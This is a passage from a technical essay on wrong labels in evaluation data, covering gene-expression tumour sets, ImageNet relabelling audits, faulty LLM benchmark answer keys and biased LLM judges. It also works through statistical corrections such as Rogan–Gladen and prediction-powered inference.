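The flip-probability model rejected the labels of 109 patients, including 9 of the 28 with contradictory tests. A robust version of the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties, rejected 68, including 7 of the 28. It fits the three quarters of patients that it can explain best, then checks every patient against that fit. A combination of three ordinary penalised models, which flags patients with an unusually strong influence on the fit, flagged 30, including 3 of the 28. About 8%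 to 10% of each list had contradictory tests, compared with 3% of all patients, so the lists are better than chance but far from conclusive. Two of the 20 patients that the flip-probability model flagged most strongly had such high HER2 gene activity that their recorded labels are almost certainly right.

In simulated data modelled on these patients, where the flipped labels were known, the flip-probability model found nearly as many wrong labels as the robust elastic net. But it also rejected about 8% of the correct labels, compared with under 1% for the elastic net. Much of the difference is probably because the flip-probability model rejects any label the classifier disagrees with. *ROSIE* instead combines three robust methods' rankings of suspect samples, so a sample has to rank high in several of them to be flagged.

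### Keeping, deleting or relabelling the suspects

Malossini and colleagues measured a linear SVM's leave-one-out error rate under four treatments of the suspect samples. In the second and third rows, the suspects are the samples doubted in at least one earlier study, 11 in the colon data. In the last row, they are the samples that the flipping method rejected.

| Treatment | Colon | Breast | Leukaemia |
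|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels kept | 19% | 14% | 1% |
| Suspects deleted | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Suspects relabelled | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Only the SVM's own suspects relabelled | 11% | 4% | 1% |

After the samples with suspect labels were deleted, the SVM made no errors on the 51 remaining colon samples, mainly because 8 of the 11 samples it had misclassified at first were no longer scored. (The paper's accuracy figure implies 12 errors, but it lists 11.) Only the other three, T8, N28 and N29, changed from wrong to right because the SVM had better training data. Scoring the original SVM on the 51 remaining samples would already have reduced its error rate to about 6%.

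Relabelling is a stricter test of whether the labels are wrong. If all the suspect samples belonged to the other class, relabelling them should work at least as well as deleting them, since it leaves more correct data to learn from. It worked much worse, and in the breast data it was no better than doing nothing. The SVM trained without the 11 colon suspects classified all 51 undisputed samples correctly, but its predictions differed from about 6 of the 62 recorded labels. Those six must therefore be suspects, and its predictions matched the recorded labels of the other five. Probably some of the suspects are mislabelled and others are correctly labelled but unusual.

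Using the SVM's own suspects improves the breast error rate most, from 14% to 4%, but the SVM is then scored against labels it chose itself. Malossini and colleagues acknowledge a small bias. I think it could be large, for the same reason that fused labels can make spam filters look more accurate than they are. The effect is plainest in the triple-negative data, where an ordinary elastic net's error rate on the remaining patients fell from 1.2% to 0% after the robust elastic net's 68 suspects were deleted.

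The treatment of suspect labels can decide a comparison between methods, as an invented example shows. Suppose we test a plain and a robust classifier on the 62 colon samples. On the 53 undisputed samples, the plain classifier makes three mistakes and the robust one makes one. On the nine suspect samples, the plain classifier disagrees with five of the recorded labels and the robust one with eight.

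| Treatment of the nine suspects | Plain classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 of 62 (12.9%) | 9 of 62 (14.5%) |
| Deleted | 3 of 53 (5.7%) | 1 of 53 (1.9%) |
| Relabelled | 7 of 62 (11.3%) | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |

The plain classifier scores better if the researcher keeps the labels and worse under the other two treatments, but it could be the better classifier even where it scores worse. If five of the nine labels are wrong and the plain classifier disagrees with exactly those five, it makes three real mistakes in all. The robust classifier disagrees with at least three correct labels and so makes at least four real mistakes.

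Suspect labels also affect which genes a classifier relies on, which often interests researchers more than its predictions do. Malossini, Blanzieri and Ng (2004), in *Assessment of SVM Reliability for Microarrays Data Analysis*, used an SVM to pick 32 genes from the breast data, then flipped 10% of the labels and repeated the selection. Only 5 of the original 32 genes were selected again. With 5% of the labels flipped (about three tumours), 8 were. So a list of marker genes could change almost completely depending on how the researcher treats nine doubtful tumours out of 49.

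### Why a robust model still needs a clean test

The flip-probability model is designed to predict the true class, so a test on recorded labels counts some of its correct answers as errors. The same test counts ordinary logistic regression as correct when it repeats any label errors it has learned. In the web-image experiment, test-label errors unrelated to either model would have shrunk the robust model's lead from 2.4 points to about 1.6. If the ordinary model had also learned the search engine's labelling errors, the measured lead would have been smaller still, or might have vanished.

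Bootkrajang and Kabán avoided this problem on the colon data by leaving the samples with suspect labels out of the test data. That is fair to both methods on the undisputed samples, but the robust model's error rate of 2.1%, against 3.7% for ordinary logistic regression, is then a difference of less than one of the 53 samples. The published standard errors of about 0.06 points measure only how much the average over 1,000 random splits would vary. All the splits reuse the same 62 samples, and new patients could easily change the result by several points.

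Leaving out the samples with doubtful labels also removes those on which a robust model should have the greatest advantage. To score models on these samples, a researcher needs evidence other than the gene data, such as the immunoblot for the breast tumours or a second pathologist's reading of the colon tissue.

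## Image classifiers and wrong labels in ImageNet

ImageNet is a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds, vehicles and kitchen tools. Developers usually compare image classifiers by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which serve as a test set. A tumour study may not be able to get a second pathologist's reading, but anyone can look at a photograph again. Several groups have relabelled these images.

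ImageNet's builders searched the web for the name of each class, then asked crowd workers whether the class was present in each picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains how this led to wrong labels. The workers judged one class at a time, so they could accept a school bus as a "passenger car" without knowing that "school bus" was also a class. Each image has only one label, even if it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. A few classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are duplicates.

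The flips are therefore item-dependent. A clear photograph of one common object nearly always has the right label, while a photograph of a cluttered desk, or of a snake that resembles another species, often has a wrong one. Classifiers also make more errors on these harder images. Crowd workers labelled the training images in the same way, so classifiers can learn the labellers' habits too.

### Two early audits

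Beyer and colleagues used a varied set of classifiers to propose classes for each image. To save effort, they kept the recorded label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, they asked five raters whether each proposed class was present, and combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method. The new label set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues discarded the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label.

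A prediction counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of the image's ReaL labels. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% under ReaL. The original labels scored 90.0% under ReaL, slightly below the two best classifiers. Recent progress also looked smaller. A gain of one point on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points under ReaL among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

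In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten test sets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning, which looks for items that a classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the recorded one. For example, a picture recorded as "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if the classifier gives it a higher cheetah probability than it gives, on average, to pictures recorded as "cheetah". The method estimates the number of wrong labels from these counts and flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of another class exceeds that of the recorded class by the most.

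Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest data sets. They chose between the recorded class, the suggested class, both, or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them chose the recorded class alone. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. For ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 5,440 flagged labels, or 5.8% of all labels in the validation set.

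### When ResNet-18 beats ResNet-50

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. They then looked only at the 1,428 images for which at least three workers had chosen the suggested class over the recorded one.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the wrong recorded labels | Accuracy on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
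| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras version) | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

On the ImageNet images whose labels were corrected, NASNet, a large network, ranks first of 34 classifiers in accuracy under the recorded labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, moves from last to first.

To simulate noisier test sets, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of the 1,428 mislabelled images from its initial 2.9%. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels when this share reaches about 9%. On the recorded labels, ResNet-50 stays ahead at any share, so above about 9% a developer without corrected labels would choose the worse classifier.

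The condition for the reversal is easy to write down. If ResNet-50 leads by d points on the correctly labelled images and trails by g points on the mislabelled ones, the two are level when

N = d / (d + g)

Here g is 82.4 − 73.7 = 8.7 points. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the accuracy of the two networks on all 50,000 recorded labels as 69.7% and 76.1%, so d is about 6.4 points and the networks would be level at N = 42%. A crossing at 9% would require a lead of only 0.9 points on the correctly labelled images. Northcutt and colleagues left out 1,488 images on which the workers agreed on no single class, but even if ResNet-50 had been right and ResNet-18 wrong on all of them, the crossing would come at 28%. The published 9% therefore seems far too low, though a reversal is possible in a test set with enough wrong labels.

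Northcutt and colleagues suggest that smaller networks are less able to learn the labellers' systematic errors. The table supports this only in part. Two versions of ResNet-50, with the same architecture, rank second and 28th on the corrected labels, and two versions of SqueezeNet, one of the smallest networks, rank 32nd and 33rd. The choice of images also affects the ranking. They were flagged using a ResNet-50, and every corrected label is a class that it had predicted instead of the recorded one, which favours networks that make similar predictions. ResNet-18 is right on 82% of these images but on only 70% of ImageNet as a whole, so they are hardly a typical sample of ambiguous photographs.

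### What 50,000 new labels show

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, who examined every validation image, not just the flagged ones, and drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing. The annotators, who could consult suggestions from models, found that about 12% of the recorded labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images with no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

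Guo uses these labels, which Volkov and colleagues call ReImageNet, and puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1%. The figure is slightly lower because Guo treats duplicate classes as one and excludes the 2% of images about which the annotators were unsure. A recorded label counts as right if any boxed object belongs to its class.

This rate lies between two estimates by Northcutt and colleagues. The lower one, 5.8%, covers only flagged images. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged images, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which brought the total to around 20%. In more than half of those cases, though, the image showed both the recorded class and another. Without these images, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

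If classifiers' errors were independent of the label errors, no classifier would have an expected accuracy above 88% on a test set with 12% wrong labels. EVA-02, one of the best classifiers, scores 90.7%, which is possible only if it repeats some of the wrong labels.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* to calculate how often this happens. Earlier in the same project, they relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes and found 2,972 in which the recorded class was absent but another ImageNet class was present. The last two columns of the table refer to those 2,972 images.

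| Model | Accuracy on all recorded labels | Repeats the wrong label | Names a class that is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 30% | 39% |

EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 learned from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP 2 learned to match images with captions, and the last two are general-purpose models that handle both text and images. The models with the most exposure to ImageNet's labels repeat the wrong ones most often. With 1,000 classes, a model whose errors were independent of the labeling errors would almost never choose the same wrong class as the label.

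Let w be the share of test images with wrong labels, r the share of those on which a classifier repeats the wrong label, and a the share on which it names a class that is present. Scoring against the recorded labels counts the first group as correct and the second as wrong, so wrong labels raise the measured error rate by

m − e = w(a − r)

In Kisel and colleagues' data, w is 9.5%. For EVA-02, a − r is −32 points, so wrong labels lower its measured error rate by about 3 points. For GPT-4o, a and r are equal, so wrong labels don't change its measured error rate. About 3 points of EVA-02's measured lead over GPT-4o therefore come from repeating labellers' mistakes. On the new labels, that lead falls from 13.7 points to 7.7. Wrong labels account for about half of the drop, and the rest comes from images with several valid answers and from images with no ImageNet object, on which Kisel and colleagues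 count any answer as correct.

Random flips shrink the gap between two classifiers without changing which one leads, but item-dependent flips can change the leader because r differs between classifiers. EfficientNetV2 leads the largest SigLIP 2 by 0.3 points on the recorded labels but trails it by 0.8 points on the labels of Volkov and colleagues.

Scanned documents are a more extreme case. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard document collection and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, yet the best published error rate is 1.2%. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, the best classifier must be reproducing nearly nine out of ten of those wrong labels. A likely reason is that 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which may have the same wrong label.

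### Why hard test sets collect wrong labels

When a test set becomes too easy, developers often build a harder one from the images that current models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when it correctly classifies a mislabeled image.

Guo measured the effect by testing 66 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the 50,000 validation images. All 66 were scored as wrong on 1,892 of the images. ReImageNet marks the labels of 1,833 of these as either right or wrong, and 61% of those labels are wrong.

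Let π now be the share of wrong labels in the full set, f the share of all images that survive the screen because every classifier fails on them, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Wrongly labelled survivors make up πc of the full set, so their share among the survivors is

θ = πc / f

Of the 48,912 images with a definite verdict, 5,410 have wrong labels, so π is 11.1%. The screen keeps 1,833 images, so f is 3.75%. About 1,120 of those have wrong labels, so c is 1,120/5,410, or 20.7%, and θ, the share of kept images with wrong labels, is 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or 61%. The screen keeps 1.6% of the correctly labelled images, so it keeps wrongly labelled images about 13 times as often as correctly labelled ones.

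Screening with a single ResNet-50 is less selective than screening with all 66 classifiers. The ResNet-50 fails on 59% of the wrongly labelled images and 19% of the others, and 28% of the images it fails on have wrong labels. Adding a classifier can remove a correctly labelled image from the set that every classifier fails on, because the new classifier may recognise the object. It removes a wrongly labelled image only if it repeats the wrong label. At least one of the 66 classifiers does so for nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled images.

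Another 26% of the remaining images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are the intended hard images, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognises. The concentration of wrong labels doesn't depend on one set of annotators, since 69% of the remaining images have wrong labels under ReaL. It also appears in ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images. Under another relabelling, 12% of all ImageNet-V2 labels are wrong, compared with 67% among the 726 images that all 66 classifiers misclassify.

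### Two ways to score a corrected test set

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes a test set built with such a screen, which kept images that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, misclassified. Because many of the labels were debatable, the researchers asked people to review them and removed 2,280 images, leaving 10,980. Guo matched about half of these to ImageNet's validation set and found that 32% of the matched images still had no correct answer among those the test accepts.

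Guo then rescored 103 classifiers in two ways. Lenient scoring adds the classes in ReImageNet to the accepted answers and keeps the old ones. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the annotators found, and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. These are the results for the best classifier:

| Scoring | Images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
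| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

Lenient scoring can only raise a score, because it accepts additional right answers without rejecting wrong ones. Strict scoring also removes successes in which the classifier named an absent class. Under strict scoring of the 4,767 images, 26% of the classifier's roughly 1,700 former errors become successes (about 440 images), and 13% of its 3,070 former successes become errors (about 400 images). The net gain is roughly 45 images, or 1 point. The gains are almost the same size under lenient scoring, so nearly all of the difference between the 8-point lenient gain and the 1-point strict gain comes from the 400 losses. The strict figure is the better estimate of accuracy on the objects in the pictures. Its 95% interval, −0.2 to 2.2 points, includes zero.

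The ranking changes little either way. Under strict scoring, classifiers in the top ten move by at most two places.

This result is consistent with that of Northcutt and colleagues, who also found that the ranking barely changed for ImageNet as it stands. They expected ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50 at 9%, but by the recalculated condition, even 32% would not be enough. The leading classifiers probably also repeat wrong labels at similar rates, in which case w(a − r) is about the same for all of them and cancels out when they are compared.

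Models trained in different ways are more likely to change places. On single-object images in ReImageNet, EVA-02 leads the largest SigLIP 2 by 2.7 points when the recorded label is right and trails it by 7.0 points when the label is wrong. By the formula for N, the two would tie if 28% of the labels were wrong, but 8.8% are. Kisel and colleagues found that EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall but 12th on wrongly labelled images of a single object. Northcutt and colleagues were right that a classifier's rank on recorded labels can be a poor guide to its rank on mislabelled images, but ImageNet has too few mislabelled images to overturn any large lead.

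Model rankings are less stable on tests made entirely of hard images. Guo took images on which at least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed and kept only the 444 whose labels both relabellings confirmed. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% on the full group to 44% on the confirmed images, and some models moved by as many as eight places in the ranking. With the strictest screen, the largest move was 13 places, but only 41 confirmed images remained, so chance could account for much of it.

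### Is relabelling a good remedy?

Crude relabelling is cheap. Northcutt and colleagues spent $1,623.29 on crowd workers for all ten data sets, at an estimated five seconds per judgment. At the same wage, five judgments on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $2,500 before fees. The study's experts took 67 seconds per image, so having two experts check every validation image would take about 1,900 hours in total. Some images take longer. Volkov and colleagues traced one photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah before changing its label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake.

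Spending more on relabeling doesn't settle what counts as a correct label. ReImageNet and ReaL disagree on whether the recorded label is right for 14% of images, more than the 11.1% of labels that Guo counts as wrong. The recorded label is wrong according to both on 3,008 images, according to ReImageNet alone on 2,402, and according to ReaL alone on 4,448. Northcutt and colleagues' experts could look up unfamiliar classes, but they initially agreed on only 77% of images.

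The results differ partly because the researchers asked annotators different questions. Beyer and colleagues asked raters to judge classes that models had proposed. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, then only for noticeable ones, because annotators who zoomed in found objects only a few dozen pixels wide. They also renamed classes whose pictures didn't match their names. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, officially means a spike of grain, but its pictures mostly show maize. Renaming a class may be sensible, but it turns wrong labels into right ones without changing any image, so the 12% depends on the class definitions as well as on the original workers' mistakes. A large effect, such as the 61% among the hardest images, survives a change of annotators, but a 1-point difference between two classifiers may not.

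A subtler problem arises if people recheck only the images that a model flags. Reviewing only the best classifier's errors on the 4,767 ImageNet-Hard images would have found the 440 unfair errors and raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 73.6%. The correct figure is 65.3%, because the classifier also had 400 undeserved successes, which the review would have missed. Beyer and colleagues took a smaller risk of this kind when they kept the labels of the 25,111 images on which all their classifiers agreed with the label, since classifiers can share a labeller's mistake. In Northcutt and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the wrong labels were on images that their method hadn't flagged, not counting images where the recorded class was also present.

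Suggestions from models can bias even a full relabelling. Kisel and colleagues showed annotators images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, and the annotators adopted or added its answer in about half of cases. Some of those corrections were surely right, but reviewing only the images where GPT-4o disagrees with the label can only raise its score. As with the fused labels for spam filters, labels that a model helped to choose may also favour similar models. Volkov and colleagues hide which model made each suggestion, but acknowledge that the suggestions may still influence the annotators. They were also adding suggestions from multimodal language models in a second round of checks, so the gains of 5 to 6 points they report for such models need some caution.

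To compare two classifiers, a researcher only needs to relabel the images on which their answers differ, because the other images don't affect the gap in accuracy. This also avoids the one-sided recheck. If the classifiers differ on 10% of the validation set, 5,000 images need new labels instead of 50,000. The annotators shouldn't know which classifier gave which answer, and they must be free to reject both. To estimate each classifier's accuracy as well as the gap, the researcher would also need to relabel a random sample of the remaining 45,000 images.

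## Language models scored by faulty answer keys and model judges

Evaluators score language models on short-answer and multiple-choice questions using the same answer key for every model. For longer answers, they often have another language model, called a judge, mark each answer right or wrong. An error in the key affects every model that attempts the question, but a judge's errors depend on the answer it is marking, so they can hurt one model more than another.

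### Audits of answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with the help of several language models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty question was about a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece, and asked what share of the drafts the larger model accepts if the two models are identical. The key's answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny rounding differences, but the correct answer is exactly 1.

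Many of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
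| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, but their order stayed the same, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. (Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained slightly less than the average.)

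The corrections slightly reduced Gemini's lead over every other model because the weaker models did surprisingly well on the changed questions. Correcting a key that marks nearly all answers as wrong should widen the gaps, since such a key takes more points from strong models than from weak ones. The gains of most models imply that the changed questions make up about 26% of the test, so Grok's corrected accuracy must be 43% on them and only about 24% on the rest.

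One likely reason is that the exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. An easy question with a wrong key would pass that screen, like the mislabelled photographs that every image classifier fails on. The audit also used models' answers to look for errors, so it probably found wrong keys most easily on questions that models can solve. The corrected scores aren't final, because they appear to include the 689 uncertain questions.

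Other recent audits found similar error rates. FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). An earlier AI-assisted review, announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, had flagged fatal errors in only about a third of the problems.

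One faulty problem can noticeably change scores on a small test. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had about 50 problems, so each was worth about 2 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. The first fixed an error by the automatic grader, and regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The second corrected a faulty problem statement, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both problems, so it could have gained about 4 points on a rival that solved neither. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem only for models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain from that correction.

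Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from fifteen older and easier tests. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the fourteen tests without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written, about twelve times as many as the 26 they kept with corrected answers. For most of the fifteen tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from badly written questions or wrong answer keys. The rest were real failures, and on most of the cleaned tests no model answered every question correctly. The counts are lower bounds, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

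In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited a medical test without seeing the other models' answers. It checked 612 questions, mostly ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models had missed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 objections. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied models. The audit included only 60 of the questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, so it would have missed most cases where the models share an error with the key. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

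As with ImageNet, correcting the key mostly left the ranking unchanged, but a model that has learned the key's errors would be an exception. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a possible case among reward models, which score other models' answers, often to train them. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers, which could happen if the model had seen the test during training. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong and each question has two possible answers, the mislabeled questions would raise such a model's measured accuracy by 2 points relative to its peers and lower its true accuracy by 2 points.

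### A judge that treats two models differently

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then gets 63 points from its right answers and 6 from its wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 69%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets 54 + 8 = 62%. The judge's errors are class-dependent flips, where the classes are "right answer" and "wrong answer". The judge's J, as defined for medical tests, is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, but the better model still scores higher.

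If the second model's wrong answers are more convincing and the judge rejects only 60% of them, that model scores 54 + 16 = 70% and overtakes the better one. The order reverses whenever the judge rejects fewer than 62.5% of the second model's wrong answers. In this example, the judge's higher error rate on those answers adds 8 points to the second model's score.

A judge's error rates can depend on which model it is scoring. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judges on answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it rejected only 40% of Qwen's wrong answers and 35% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, but the judge's verdicts put Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at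 82.6%. A second judge, from the Gemma family, also ranked Qwen higher.

Fiedler's judges had the hard task of deciding whether a model's reasoning led to the right answer without seeing its final answer or the answer key. Judges that can compare an answer with a key should do better, but they also make errors that depend on the model being judged.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned a set of olympiad problems and had two judges mark five models' answers to 4,181 of them. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge, the judge that came with the test. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher, so changing the judge shifted the gap between these two models by almost 16 points.

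The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Excluding 14 cases with a faulty question or reference answer, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equivalent expressions as different. In one case it rejected a correct fraction that GPT-5 hadn't simplified in the same way as the reference answer. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge but not much evidence of how often GPT-5 mini is right, since the mathematicians didn't look at answers on which the judges agreed.

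Some scoring errors occur because a model judge follows a faulty answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The reference listed four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general rule that also covered the missing ones. GPT-5 mini, the judge, marked this correct answer wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference.

### Correcting the judge's score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting a judge's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which medical researchers use for imperfect tests. People grade an audit sample of answers, and comparing their grades with the judge's gives the judge's two error rates. For the first model above, the formula gives (69 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 70%. For the second, using the judge's error rates on that model's answers, it gives (70 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 60%.

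To save money, an evaluator might audit only one model and use the same error rates for both. The corrected accuracies are then 70% and 71.4% with the first model's rates, or 58% and 60% with the second's. The worse model comes out ahead either way, because applying the same increasing function to both scores can't change their order. The correction also divides the measured gap by J, which makes the worse model's lead larger.

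Lee and colleagues show that the judge's error rates can be reused if its behaviour depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's main criticism is that this condition often fails when the answers come from different models. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large is the judge.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
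|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

The shared correction is worse than no correction in both subjects. Separate corrections avoid a confident wrong answer, but the interval for biology is too wide to be informative because the formula divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers.

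Verifying that two models have the same error rates is also hard. In mathematics, Fiedler audited about 430 answers per model and found a difference in J of 0.12, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, but the shared correction gave a clearly wrong result.

### Prediction-powered inference

The last row of the table uses a version of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages the judge's scores over all answers, then adds the average correction that people made in the audit sample.

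Suppose the judge marks 5,000 of the first model's answers and accepts 69%. People grade a random 200 of them and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The judge accepted 126 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, which is also 69%. People found 70% right, so the correction is +1 point and the estimate is 70%. For the second model, the judge accepts 70% of all the answers. People grade a random 200 and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge accepted 108 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones, which is 70%. People found only 60% right, so the correction is −10 points and the estimate is 60%.

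PPI requires only a random audit sample of the same model's answers. We don't need to know why the judge errs or whether it errs more often on some kinds of answers.

Both estimates vary by chance for two reasons, since the judge marks a limited number of answers and people audit an even smaller number. An interval has to include both sources. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, let p be the share of answers the judge accepts, θ now the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. With n judged answers, and m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the audit, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

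[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

For the first model, the 5,000 judged answers contribute only about 7% of the variance and the audit contributes the rest, so having the judge mark more answers would reduce it very little.

PPI has a smaller variance because it doesn't divide by J. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a large random audit it always beats the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ improves on it by choosing how much to rely on the judge:

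estimate = people's average in the audit + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. The best λ is about 0.66 for the first model and 0.55 for the second.

The next table compares the methods on the two models. The first two columns of figures give the half-width of the 95% interval, in points, with 5,000 judged and 200 audited answers per model. The other two give the number of audited answers needed for an interval of ±5 points with unlimited judged answers.

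| Method | First model, ± | Second model, ± | First model, audit for ±5 | Second model, audit for ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 | 6.8 | 320 | 370 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.8 | 11.0 | 350 | 920 |
| PPI | 5.2 | 6.5 | 200 | 320 |
| PPI++ | 4.7 | 5.8 | 170 | 260 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than throwing the judge's verdicts away, even for the first model, whose judge is fairly good.

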